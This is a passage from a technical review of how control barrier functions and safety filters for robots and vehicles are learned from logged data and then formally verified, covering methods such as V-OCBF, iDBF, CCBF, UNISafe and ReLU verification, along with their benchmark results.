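h(x) = min{ℓ(x), h(x′)},

where x′ is the recorded next state. Without a discount, and leaving aside the constant solutions, h(x) is then the smallest ℓ on the rest of the trajectory. It measures how close to failure the logged policy comes, instead of the best that any policy could do.

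This is how So and colleagues build a barrier from any fixed policy, and the barrier is valid because following the policy never lowers h. (They use the opposite sign, so positive values mark unsafe states.) The quality of the certified set depends on the policy. If drivers always brake at 2.5 m/s², then h = d − v²/5, which certifies a car travelling at 20 m/s only if it is at least 80 m from the wall. If a driver never brakes, h is negative whenever the car is moving towards the wall, even though full braking would often prevent a crash.

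So and colleagues also show that a filter built from this h, whatever controller it corrects, keeps the system safe from at least the states where the original policy was safe. The filtered controller may even be safer than the original policy, so they treat it as the new policy, learn its h and repeat. They tested this on two simulated quadcopters that had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a faster moving obstacle. The starting policy flew in circles and ignored both requirements. Two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, about 90% below the next best method. But each round needs new trajectories from the improved controller, and they say the method requires an accurate model. With a fixed log, the engineer has to find the better actions among those already recorded.

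### The expectile loss

In a log from several drivers, some actions are often better than others because the drivers reacted differently to similar situations. Suppose two recorded transitions start from the same state and lead to states with h = −0.5 and h = 0.6. If ℓ is larger than both values and we ignore the small discount term, training with ordinary squared error learns the average, 0.05, which is not the value of either driver's policy.

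If the drivers chose different controls, the correct value is 0.6, since the filter can do what the better driver did. Taking the highest recorded successor would give this answer, but a single faulty sensor reading could then decide the value. Tayal and colleagues use a softer rule, the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning, a method for offline reinforcement learning (learning a policy from a fixed log). With y as the target minus h(x), the loss is

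τy² if y ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)y² if y < 0.

The target is (1 − β)ℓ(x) + β min{ℓ(x), h(x′)}, with the recorded x′. With τ = 0.9, being too low costs nine times as much as being too high by the same amount. For the two successors, training looks for the number m that minimises

0.9(0.6 − m)² + 0.1(−0.5 − m)²,

which is m = 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.49. This is close to the better outcome, and training never had to guess where an untried control would lead.

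The result also depends on how common the good action is. If only one driver in ten made the choice that leads to 0.6, the 0.9-expectile is back at 0.05. Raising τ to 0.99 brings the expectile to about 0.51. Learning from rare evasive manoeuvres therefore requires a high τ, but a high τ also makes the fit more sensitive to bad records.

A high τ is dangerous mainly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose both drivers braked equally hard, but one of them hit a patch of ice. The filter cannot control whether a car hits ice, and half the cars in this state will slide into a state with h = −0.5. A value of 0.49 then certifies the original state as safe when its value should be negative. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that a high τ can overfit to lucky outcomes, and they expect it to work best when the dynamics are deterministic.

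Implicit Q-learning itself handles chance with two functions. The first gives the value of a state and a control together, averaged over what happened next. The second gives the value of the state by taking the expectile over the controls only. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for driving data, with a parameter that moves the state's value towards that of the best action in the data. In the ice example, this would give 0.05 instead of 0.49, which is less optimistic but still positive for a state from which half the cars fail. A barrier that has to hold in the worst case would need −0.5.

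### How V-OCBF performed

V-OCBF also needs a surrogate dynamics model at run time, because the filter evaluates ∇h·f̂ and ∇h·ĝ. Tayal and colleagues don't use this surrogate to train the barrier. They add a heavily penalised slack variable to the filter so that it returns a control even where none satisfies the derivative condition. They report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments.

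Their main test used the vehicle described above, with data from 1,500 simulated runs under random steering. The nominal controller was a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The baselines included FISOR, an offline reinforcement-learning method that also learns a safe region but has no filter, and two barriers designed to avoid unfamiliar states: iDBF, and CCBF by Tabbara and Sibai. The table gives the share of 500 test episodes without a collision, averaged over five training seeds.

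| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning without a filter | 48.9% |
| Robey and colleagues' barrier | 92.5% |
| iDBF | 92.9% |
| CCBF | 93.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% |

V-OCBF also earned the most task reward, but the vehicle collected reward only until it collided, so the reward and safety scores are not independent. The safety result is good for a barrier learned entirely from a log, although the vehicle still collided in about one episode in 60.

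The test conditions also favour the method. The simulated vehicle is deterministic, so a better successor state always comes from a better action. Random steering covers the whole range of controls, which helps both the expectile loss and the surrogate. A log from one careful driver would lack both the determinism and the coverage.

Most of the gain over the other barriers seems to come from the value recursion rather than from the expectile. With τ = 0.5, which is ordinary squared-error training, 96.5% of the episodes were already safe, slightly more than with FISOR. Safety rose to 97.7% at τ = 0.9 and 98.3% at τ = 0.99. Tayal and colleagues say they used 0.9 in their main experiments, but the headline figure of 98.3% matches their result for 0.99.

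They also varied the use of the surrogate:

| Barrier training | Model in the filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Logged transitions | True dynamics | 99.5% |
| Logged transitions | Surrogate | 98.3% |
| Logged transitions | Surrogate trained for half as long | 97.0% |
| Logged transitions | Surrogate trained for a quarter as long | 96.3% |
| Through the surrogate | Surrogate | 94.6% |

Using a poor surrogate in the filter did less harm than training the barrier through a good one. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's predictions for actions missing from the data. This explanation is not entirely convincing here, because the random steering covered all the allowed turn rates. Another possible cause is the recursion, which takes the maximum over predicted successors. This tends to select predictions that are too optimistic, and the recursion then passes those errors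 back to earlier states.

In another test, a boat had to avoid two obstacles in a river. The midstream current runs at 2 units per second and the boat's own top speed is 1, so it has to start moving sideways long before it reaches an obstacle. V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 88.4% for Robey and colleagues' barrier and 85.8% for FISOR. Looking ahead should help most in this kind of problem, and the gap was larger than for the vehicle.

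### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Tayal and colleagues also tested V-OCBF on five simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Each robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. They set ℓ to the speed limit minus the current speed and trained on public logs of about 249,000 to 2.1 million entries. V-OCBF had the fewest violations on all five robots, close to zero, with satisfactory rewards. The other learned barriers did much worse than they had on the vehicle. FISOR remained competitive but was less consistently safe than V-OCBF.

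The choice of τ made a large difference on these logs, which are not fully deterministic. The table gives the reward for three robots and the benchmark's cost for speeding, which was zero for all three at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9.

| Robot | Reward, τ = 0.5 | Reward, τ = 0.9 | Reward, τ = 0.99 | Cost, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565 | 792 | 735 | 0.02 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | 680 | 583 | 0.05 |
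| Hopper | 97 | 770 | 527 | 0.27 |

With τ = 0.5, the barrier was so conservative that two of the robots collected very little reward. With τ = 0.99, all three robots exceeded the speed limit in some runs, as one would expect if the barrier had learned from lucky transitions. The best value therefore depends on how much randomness the log contains, and engineers may have to find it by testing on the robot, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Exceeding a speed limit is also a milder failure than a crash, since the robot can slow down afterwards.

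The theoretical guarantee for V-OCBF is much weaker than these results might suggest. Tayal and colleagues prove that a control satisfying the condition keeps the machine in C for one step, provided that h and its derivatives along the dynamics are exact. A trained network and a fitted surrogate do not meet that assumption, and Tayal and colleagues say that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate. The gradient is a particular weak point because the filter relies on ∇h, but the training loss contains only values of h and the networks use the non-smooth ReLU activation.

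### Value barriers from images

A value function can also take a latent state as input. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model (an encoder and a surrogate for the latent dynamics) on a robot's camera images, then learns h inside that model by reinforcement learning. People label each image as failed or not failed, for example by whether a bag has spilled, because judging how close an image is to a spill is much harder.

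These labels cause a problem for the filter. A classifier trained on them jumps at the edge of the failure set and is nearly flat elsewhere. If this classifier serves as ℓ, then h is nearly flat too, and the filter cannot tell a slightly risky action from a safe one until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the slope of h is at most the slope of ℓ times

max{1, (1 − β)/(1 − βL_f)},

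where L_f bounds how far two nearby states can move apart in one step, relative to their distance. The bound requires βL_f < 1, so with β = 0.99 the states may separate by only about 1% per step. It implies that a smoother ℓ gives a smoother h.

They therefore train ℓ with a penalty that pulls the size of its gradient towards a chosen value on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty needs no extra labels. In a simulated vehicle task, it cut the largest single-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and classification stayed about as accurate.

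They found another mismatch in the training data. Reinforcement learning for safety mostly covers the states a very cautious policy would reach and the actions it would take, but the filter has to evaluate the actions of a policy for completing a task. They therefore take half of their training trajectories from the task policy.

Their filter also evaluates candidate controls without using the world model to predict the next state for each one. They train a network, Q(z, u), to estimate the value of taking control u now and the safest controls afterwards. The filter samples thousands of controls, discards those that would keep less than a fixed fraction of the current value, and picks the remaining control closest to the task policy's choice. Evaluating 7,600 samples took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each next state with the world model took 115 milliseconds for 30 samples and ran out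 of memory at 50.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the new filter on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The task policy alone succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. A simpler filter, which switches to the safest policy whenever the task policy's action looks unsafe, prevented every spill but still succeeded in only 38%, because the arm often stalled. The new filter also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80%. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%, and they claim no formal guarantee.

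All the remaining failures came from one starting position, where the filtered arm failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into states unlike those in the task policy's training data, and the policy could not continue the task from there.

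## Failure on states the data do not cover

A filter causes distribution shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those that occur in use, when it pushes a robot arm into states absent from its task policy's training data. Every barrier learned from a log faces this problem, because a filter must sometimes change the controls to be useful.

The shift occurs even when the barrier is correct. Suppose the logged drivers approach the wall at 20 m/s, start braking at 80 m and hold 2.5 m/s² until they stop. A filter with the correct h = d − v²/10 and κ = 0.5 corrects a nominal controller that never brakes. The filter also starts braking at 80 m, but only as hard as the derivative condition requires, which is very gently at first. Two seconds later the car is 42 m from the wall at 16.7 m/s, whereas the drivers were 55 m away at that speed. The correct barrier handles this state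 well, but the drivers' log has no data there for fitting a learned barrier.

With a simulator, engineers can run the filter, label the states it visits, retrain the barrier and repeat. Tabbara and Sibai explain that once this process converges, the training states match the states met in use, and ordinary statistical bounds apply. This is impossible with a fixed log, and on a real machine the extra runs could cause crashes. Yu and colleagues note that without new data, nothing corrects a wrong label in a region the log does not cover. The margin theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that the samples cover the region.

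### What goes wrong, and how it looks in a test run

The simplest failure is a false positive, a state where h is positive although the machine can no longer avoid failure. Suppose the log contains no speeds above 20 m/s, and the network extrapolates the boundary linearly beyond that speed. At 30 m/s it then puts the boundary at 80 m instead of 90 m. A car that comes round a bend at 30 m/s and finds the wall 85 m ahead has h = 5, but it cannot stop in time. Even under full braking, h falls below zero after 0.6 seconds. In a test run of this failure, h is positive at first, the filter finds no control that satisfies the derivative condition, and h turns negative before the crash. If h is also positive at the failure itself, for example because the log lacks that type of obstacle, h stays positive until the impact and the filter may never intervene.

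The gradient of h can also be wrong where its value is right. On the drivers' path d = v²/5, so the correct barrier equals d/2 there, and the function h = d/2 matches it at every logged state. The two functions also score the same on the derivative condition with the recorded controls, because they change identically along the recorded motion. But h = d/2 does not depend on speed, so a filter that uses it computes the same dh/dt whether the car brakes or coasts. At 20 m/s the filter accepts coasting until the car is 40 m from the wall. From then on it rejects every control, although at 40 m full braking would still just stop the car in time. This failure shows up as a filter that rejects every control, or steers the wrong way, in a state where h has the correct sign and a safe control exists.

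A surrogate model that is wrong about untried actions causes a different pattern. Suppose the logged drivers never brake harder than 3 m/s², and the road is too slippery for the tyres to deliver more. The surrogate extrapolates and predicts that a command of 5 m/s² decelerates the car at 5 m/s². At 40 m and 20 m/s, the filter commands full braking and the surrogate predicts that h will stay constant, but h actually falls at 8 m/s. The control satisfies the barrier condition according to the surrogate, but the measured next state differs from the predicted one. This gap is usually largest where the filter has changed the control most. Engineers can therefore distinguish a bad surrogate from a bad barrier by recording h, the predicted next state and the measured next state.

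### Labelling the results of unlikely actions as unsafe

In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) place negatives around the data without any examples of failure. Their method, iDBF, first uses behaviour cloning to train a policy that gives a probability density over controls at each state. At every demonstrated state, it samples random controls and keeps those whose density is below a threshold p. A surrogate predicts the state each of these controls would lead to one time step later, and training pushes h below zero at those predicted states. The demonstrated states are the positives, and the recorded controls enter the derivative condition as usual.

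The resulting negatives form a layer around the data, like Robey and colleagues' shell, but the method can be used without knowing the layer's shape, so it also works in a latent space learned from images. If the demonstrators never enter an unrecoverable state, a control that leads into one should be unlikely under the cloned policy, so the method labels the resulting state as a negative. The method still relies on the surrogate to predict the effects of actions missing from the log, although predicting only one step limits the error.

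Castañeda and colleagues tested iDBF on two simulated tasks with camera images. A robot seen from above had to cross a room with a block in the middle, and a car with a forward-facing camera had to follow a corridor with four corners. iDBF reduced the share of time spent in collision from 46.72% to 0.28% for the robot and from 81.00% to 1.56% for the car. The robot's figures include time outside the room. They also tested a simpler filter that applied the density threshold directly to each proposed control. With the strictest threshold, the robot still spent 2.48% of the time in collision and the car 8.78%, and the filter changed the controls considerably more than iDBF did. The simpler filter was at a disadvantage because it passed the original control through whenever none of 200 sampled controls met the threshold.

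The results are good over 20 runs per task, but Castañeda and colleagues say they cannot guarantee invariance because training imposes the conditions only at samples.

### A penalty instead of a label

The barrier by Tabbara and Sibai, CCBF, only lowers h at unfamiliar states and doesn't label them unsafe. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log. For each safe logged state x, training samples random controls v, and the surrogate predicts the state x_v that each would lead to. The conservative term is

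w_c · average over x of [T ln Σ_v exp(h(x_v)/T) − h(x′)],

where x′ is the logged next state, w_c is a weight and T is a temperature. The part with the logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth function that approaches the largest h(x_v) as T shrinks. It puts the most pressure on the highest values. With T = 0.7 and three sampled states where h is 1.0, 0.3 and −0.4, about two-thirds of the push falls on the first.

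The penalty also lowers h at sampled states that are familiar and safe. The ordinary losses raise h again at those states but not at unfamiliar ones, so h ends up lower at the unfamiliar states.

Training could also reduce the bracket by raising h(x′), which would inflate h along the logged trajectories. Tabbara and Sibai prevent this by detaching h(x′) from the gradient, so that training treats it as a constant. They want the labels and the derivative condition to determine h at familiar states. Inflating h matters more for a barrier than inflating values does in Q-learning, because adding a constant to h moves the boundary of C, while adding one to every action's value leaves the best action unchanged. In the image-based navigation test, the average collision rate was 1.3% with detaching and 46.7% without it.

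### How CCBF performed

Tabbara and Sibai compared CCBF with iDBF and with a neural barrier trained without the conservative term. In image-based navigation, they used three nominal controllers: a hand-designed one that heads for the goal, one cloned from all the logged runs, and one cloned from only the safe runs. In Safety Gymnasium's Swimmer task, a swimming robot has to stay under a speed limit, and a cost of 1 corresponds to 20 time steps above it. The table gives the percentage of navigation episodes with a collision and the Swimmer cost averaged over five nominal controllers.

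| Filter | Goal-seeking | Clone, all runs | Clone, safe runs | Average collisions | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCBF | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.59 |
| Plain neural barrier | 20.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 2.34 |
| iDBF | 80.0% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 34.7% | 5.1 |
| No filter | not reported | 36.0% | 22.0% | 29.0% | 1.49 |

iDBF's average collision rate is higher than the unfiltered average, which leaves out the goal-seeking controller. On the two clones alone, all three filters lowered the collision rate, from 29.0% without a filter to 12.0% with iDBF, 11.0% with the plain barrier and 0% with CCBF. Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier often violates the derivative condition for some states and controls, and that the nominal controller determines which states and controls the filter has to evaluate.

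In Swimmer, the plain barrier and iDBF were worse than no filter. With iDBF, the robot spent about 100 time steps per run above the speed limit, compared with 30 without a filter. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that filtering causes a larger distribution shift in Swimmer than in their other locomotion task, where the plain barrier reduced the cost. CCBF cut the Swimmer cost by about 60% for a 6% loss of reward. The clone of the safe runs had a cost of only 0.12 with no filter, so a careful nominal controller alone was safer than an average one with a good filter. Adding CCBF to that clone reduced the cost further, to 0.03. For the locomotion tests, Tabbara and Sibai selected the best settings and training checkpoints for their barriers, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

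In the vehicle test by Tayal and colleagues, CCBF's lead over iDBF was less than one percentage point.

### When recorded paths lie close together

iDBF had its worst results in a simpler version of the navigation task, where the barrier received the robot's position instead of an image. The robot reached its goal in only 5.8% of episodes, compared with more than 93% for the other two barriers, which had no collisions. With the goal-seeking controller, iDBF collided in every episode.

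Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to the spacing of the recorded paths. Suppose two paths run east, 0.3 units apart. The robot can move 0.3 units along an axis in one time step, so one step north from the southern path ends on the northern one. The cloned policy's training data contain no robot turning north from the southern path, so iDBF labels the end point unsafe. But that point is also labeled safe because it is on the northern path, so the network gets contradictory labels across the region that the data cover best. Images from different runs lie farther apart, so these contradictions are less common in the image-based task.

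The variety of recorded actions may matter as much as the distance between paths. iDBF worked for Castañeda and colleagues, who recorded 5,000 short runs in a room 10 m wide. Their robot moved at random, and they discarded every run that broke the rules, so the cloned policy would have assigned low probability mainly to dangerous actions. Tabbara and Sibai's data came from a controller heading for a goal, and a policy cloned from it also assigns low probability to many harmless actions.

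Tabbara and Sibai found that a large threshold p, such as 0.1, often led to a barrier with the same value everywhere unless they retuned the other settings. They also tried an extreme version that labels the result of every random action unsafe. In Swimmer, this version had a cost of 6.6 to 6.9, depending on network size, which supports their choice to use a penalty instead of a label.

### Staying where the data are dense

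One could instead estimate the density P(x, u) of the logged states and controls and reject any control u for which P(x, u) is below a limit c. This has the same problem as a classifier of failed states, because an allowed control can lead to a state where every control is rejected.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by looking at the whole future. Their function G must satisfy two conditions. It is never below −log P(x, u), and from every pair (x, u) some next control u′ keeps G from rising. If a machine starts with G ≤ −log c, it can then stay forever at densities of at least c. The best such function is

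G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of max{−log P(x₀, u₀), −log P(x₁, u₁), …}.

It gives the lowest density that the machine must pass through under the best plan. Splitting off the first step gives the recursion

G(x, u) = max{−log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(x′, u′)}.

This is the recursion for a value-function barrier, with the sign reversed and log-density in place of the distance to failure. Logged transitions are enough to train G, so the method needs no model of the dynamics.

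Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit does not remove the problem. Suppose a log shows robots walking to the left or right end of a corridor. They always stop at the left end, but each does something different at the right end, so no single action is common there. If going right earns more reward, a planner will find only steps that are common in the log until the right end comes within its horizon, and the log contains no examples of turning back from there. Kang and colleagues construct such a log for any planning horizon. A controller limited by G would go left from the start.

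How much of the data G keeps depends on the controller used to collect them. Kang and colleagues computed G for a system that spirals outward when left alone. They found that the system could be kept at high density in most of the dense region when the data came from a stabilising controller, but only in a small region near the origin when the data came from random controls centred on zero.

Kang and colleagues combined G with a planner that used a learned dynamics model, and tested it in simulation on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. At the best threshold for each method, the planner earned more reward in all three tasks with G than with a plain density limit or a limit on the disagreement between several models. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, and with an intermediate one it hopped to its target. With a strict threshold it stood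 still, which kept it among familiar states but did not accomplish the task.

Errors in G and a discount factor both weaken the guarantee. With β = 0.99 and no other error, the guaranteed log-density falls from −5 to about −14 after 100 steps.

### Measuring what a world model has not learned

A learned world model's predictions can look plausible even for states its training data do not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden zone. When they used the model to predict a drive into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. Each predicted image looked ordinary, so a test that examines only the predicted state detects nothing unusual. In a related experiment, a filter based on such a test recognised 56% of the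 unsafe states, compared with 95% for their method.

Their method, UNISafe, examines the transition instead. Several networks each predict the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution, and the filter computes

D = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

If the outcome is random but well covered by the data, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and D is zero. If the data contain no examples of this action, the networks tend to make different predictions and D is large. D therefore measures missing knowledge and is largely unaffected by randomness that more data could not remove.

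Seo and colleagues choose the limit D_max using conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from held-out data. They compute a high quantile of D on each held-out trajectory and rank the results. With 99 trajectories and a 10% error rate, D_max is the 90th smallest. D then has at least a 90% probability of staying below D_max for nearly all steps of a new trajectory from the same source. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar transitions.

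The filter then counts unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) had already computed a value function inside a world model, with a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative at known failures. UNISafe replaces ℓ with

min{ℓ(z), w(D_max − D)}, where w > 0 is a weight.

The value recursion then carries low values back to states from which the machine cannot avoid a known failure or an unfamiliar transition. When the task policy's action would lead to such a state, a fallback policy takes over.

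Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row of the table summarises results from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
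| Known failures and unfamiliarity (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| As UNISafe, but randomness also counts as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate to one run in five, but it replaced the task policy's action 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that used only known failures. Treating randomness as unfamiliarity prevented slightly more failures, but then more than a quarter of the runs never finished.

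Seo and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed the controls from 50 runs in which the tower collapsed, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without uncertainty. They caution that the networks measuring D are separate from the world model and may not reflect the model's true uncertainty.

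### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Tayal and colleagues object that iDBF and CCBF stay so close to the recorded data that they certify much less than the true safe set. Their own method, V-OCBF, avoids only untried actions. Too much caution can stop a system from completing its task, as with the hopper that stood still and the block-pulling runs that ran out of time.

States that the data cover well can also be dangerous. Yu and colleagues' pedestrian log includes many deliberate failures, so a density model trained on it would assign high density to states leading up to a collision. iDBF avoids this by requiring safe demonstrations. Kang and colleagues state that they aim to keep learned models reliable, which is different from physical safety, and that predictions can be inaccurate even for inputs similar to the training data.

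The reply to the first objection is that excluding unfamiliar states gives up only safety claims that the data never supported. Collecting more data can allow those states to be included again, and Seo and colleagues suggest using the models' uncertainty to decide what to collect. The loss in performance can also be small. In navigation from positions, CCBF reached the goal in 93.1% of episodes and the plain barrier in 93.5%. Because familiarity differs from safety, it may help to use information about both. In the block-pulling experiments, combining them led to fewer failures than using either alone.

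This reply is convincing for ordinary operation but not for emergencies, when the only safe control may be one nobody has recorded. Suppose the logged drivers never brake harder than 2.5 m/s², and an obstacle appears 45 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The car must brake at about 4.4 m/s² or more to avoid a crash. The log contains neither braking this hard nor a crash, so a filter that relies on familiarity alone has little basis for preferring hard braking. Someone has to record full braking first, for example on a test track.

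## Verifying a trained barrier

Verification searches for violations that training samples and test runs can miss. A counterexample is a state with h ≥ 0 that either lies in the failure set or has no allowed control satisfying the derivative condition. An exact check proves that a chosen region contains no counterexamples, while a statistical check only shows that they are rare among states drawn from a particular distribution.

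An exact proof covers a trajectory only while it stays in the chosen region. Zhao and colleagues, who train a controller and a barrier together, use a definition of safety that does not cover failures after a trajectory leaves the region. This is harmless in their path-following example because they mark all states near the region's edge as unsafe, so a certified car cannot reach the edge.

### Satisfiability solvers

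A satisfiability solver takes a formula stating that a counterexample exists and looks for values that make it true. Alessandro Abate and colleagues built the Fossil tool around such solvers. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains what the answers from two common solvers prove. If the dynamics are polynomial and the barrier is a ReLU network, an "unsatisfiable" result from Z3 proves the condition, and a "satisfiable" result comes with a real counterexample. dReal also handles sines and exponentials, but it works to a numerical tolerance. Its "unsatisfiable" result is still a proof, but a counterexample it reports may be false. For the braking car with h = d − v²/10, full braking gives dh/dt = 0 at every boundary state, so dReal could report a counterexample even though the barrier is valid.

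These solvers become much slower as the network grows. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues timed them on a benchmark with two state variables in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023). On networks with one hidden layer, dReal took 0.4 seconds for 20 neurons and 1.3 seconds for 32, but had not finished the 64-neuron network after three hours. Z3 finished only the network with two layers of ten neurons, in 16 seconds.

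The usual formula also fixes a controller, so a good barrier can fail verification because of the controller. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an aircraft must avoid a tree trunk. At the counterexample state dReal returned, the barrier function h fell at a rate of 1.30 under the nominal controller but would have risen slightly with zero control. The controller caused the failure, and a safety filter would have corrected its action.

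### Going through a ReLU network piece by piece

A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or its input, so a mixed-integer program can describe it with one variable that is 0 or 1. If the input z lies between l < 0 and m > 0, the output v satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ ma, v ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces v = z, and setting a = 0 forces v = 0. Qingye Zhao and colleagues used such programs in 2022 to check barriers. According to Ren and colleagues, the method encloses the possible values of dh/dt in a larger set and checks the condition over that set, so a valid barrier can fail the check if the enclosure is too loose. They also object that the method assigns ReLU a slope at zero, where its slope is undefined.

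Zhang and colleagues show why such kinks matter. Their example is the system

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u and h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. C is a diamond. On each of its four sides, some control keeps h from falling. At the top corner, (0, 1), the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5, so no control satisfies both. Any state in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2 eventually leaves it, because x₂ keeps rising whatever u is. A random sample would almost never land exactly on the corner.

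The method checks the corners of h, where its linear pieces meet, separately from the pieces themselves. It first divides the state space into boxes and discards those where bounds on h rule out h = 0. In the remaining boxes, it lists the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons and uses linear programs to keep those that meet the boundary of C. Each combination gives a piece on which h is linear and its gradient is constant. The method then checks each piece, and every intersection of pieces, for a state where no allowed control satisfies the required inequality. If the control limits are linear, such a state exists exactly when some non-negative multipliers combine the limits and the inequality into a contradiction at that state. The method therefore searches for a state and multipliers together, without needing a particular controller.

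The boundary check proves that some controller can keep the machine in C, but not that a filter with a given rate function α finds an allowed control at every state inside C.

The exact check took 2 seconds for the two-variable benchmark with 64 neurons and 108 seconds with 1,024. For the aircraft, which has three state variables, it took 3.3 hours with two layers of 64 neurons. For a satellite with six state variables, it took 89 seconds with three layers of 8 neurons and 3.9 hours with three layers of 32, which produced 207,405 pieces. Checking one barrier with eight state variables took only 35 seconds, but that barrier had a single layer of 16 neurons. *SEEV* (2024) saves time by trying simpler sufficient conditions first and running the exact check only where they fail.

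Ren and colleagues point out that the method may have to examine up to 2ⁿ − 1 intersections if n pieces meet at a point, and that it relies on nonlinear optimisation, which can miss a counterexample if the solver stops at a local minimum. Their own method needs only the pieces themselves. It finds one piece on the boundary by repeatedly halving a line segment between a state with h > 0 and one with h < 0, then moves to neighbouring pieces through shared faces. It applies only to systems without a control input, so a designer would have to fix the controller first.

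The new method checked 24 trained barriers for systems with two to six state variables and proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. Zhang and colleagues' method verified 5 of them and returned no verdict on the rest. With six state variables, enlarging the network from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 12 made the new method about 90 times slower.

### Bounds and splitting, step by step

Another approach bounds the barrier conditions over a whole region at once, and splits the region if the bounds are too loose. The system dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, from the section on polynomial barriers, shows how this works. Take h = 0.16 − x² and α(h) = h. For x ≥ 0 the best control is u = −0.5, and the derivative condition becomes

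q(x) = 0.16 + x − 3x² ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 0.4.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Over the whole range x is at least 0 and 3x² is at most 0.48, so q is at least −0.32, which proves nothing. Splitting helps:

| Range of x | Lower bound on q | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | −0.32 | Split |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.04 | Proved |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.12 | Split |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.09 | Proved |
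| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.02 | Split |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.09 | Proved |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | 0.03 | Proved |

Linear bounds do better because they reflect how x and x² rise together. On this range x² ≤ 0.4x, so q ≥ 0.16 − 0.2x, which is never below 0.08, and one step is enough.

The largest valid barrier for this system is h = 0.25 − x², for which q is zero at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic never finishes there, because its lower bound on q over any range from a to 0.5 is a − 0.5, which is negative for every a < 0.5. Training with a derivative margin γ_d therefore also makes the barrier easier to verify.

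Nikolaus Vertovec and colleagues, in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply linear bounds to neural barriers as follows:

1. Cover the region with simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions.
2. In each simplex, enclose every activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs it can receive. Passing these lines through the layers gives one linear function above h and one below it. If the upper one is negative throughout, the simplex contains no certified states and needs no further check.
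3. Bound ∇h in the same way. The gradient is a product of terms from the different layers, so the method needs linear bounds on products. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which gives ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.
4. Replace f and g by their linear approximations at the simplex's centre, plus a bound on the remainder.
5. Combine these into a linear lower bound on the derivative condition, choosing for each control whichever limit gives the better value. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so if the bound is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the simplex.
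6. Otherwise, use the opposite bounds to look for a definite counterexample. If there is none, split the simplex along its longest edge and repeat.

Checking the derivative condition with the chosen α throughout C also shows that the filter has an allowed control at every certified state. Most of the splitting happens where h or the margin in the derivative condition is close to zero.

Vertovec and colleagues verified six tanh barriers for systems with two to four state variables, on a computer with an ordinary graphics card. Verifying two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal needed about 11 and 30 minutes. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. Another barrier with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and used about three million simplices, so difficulty depends on the system as well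 as the network.

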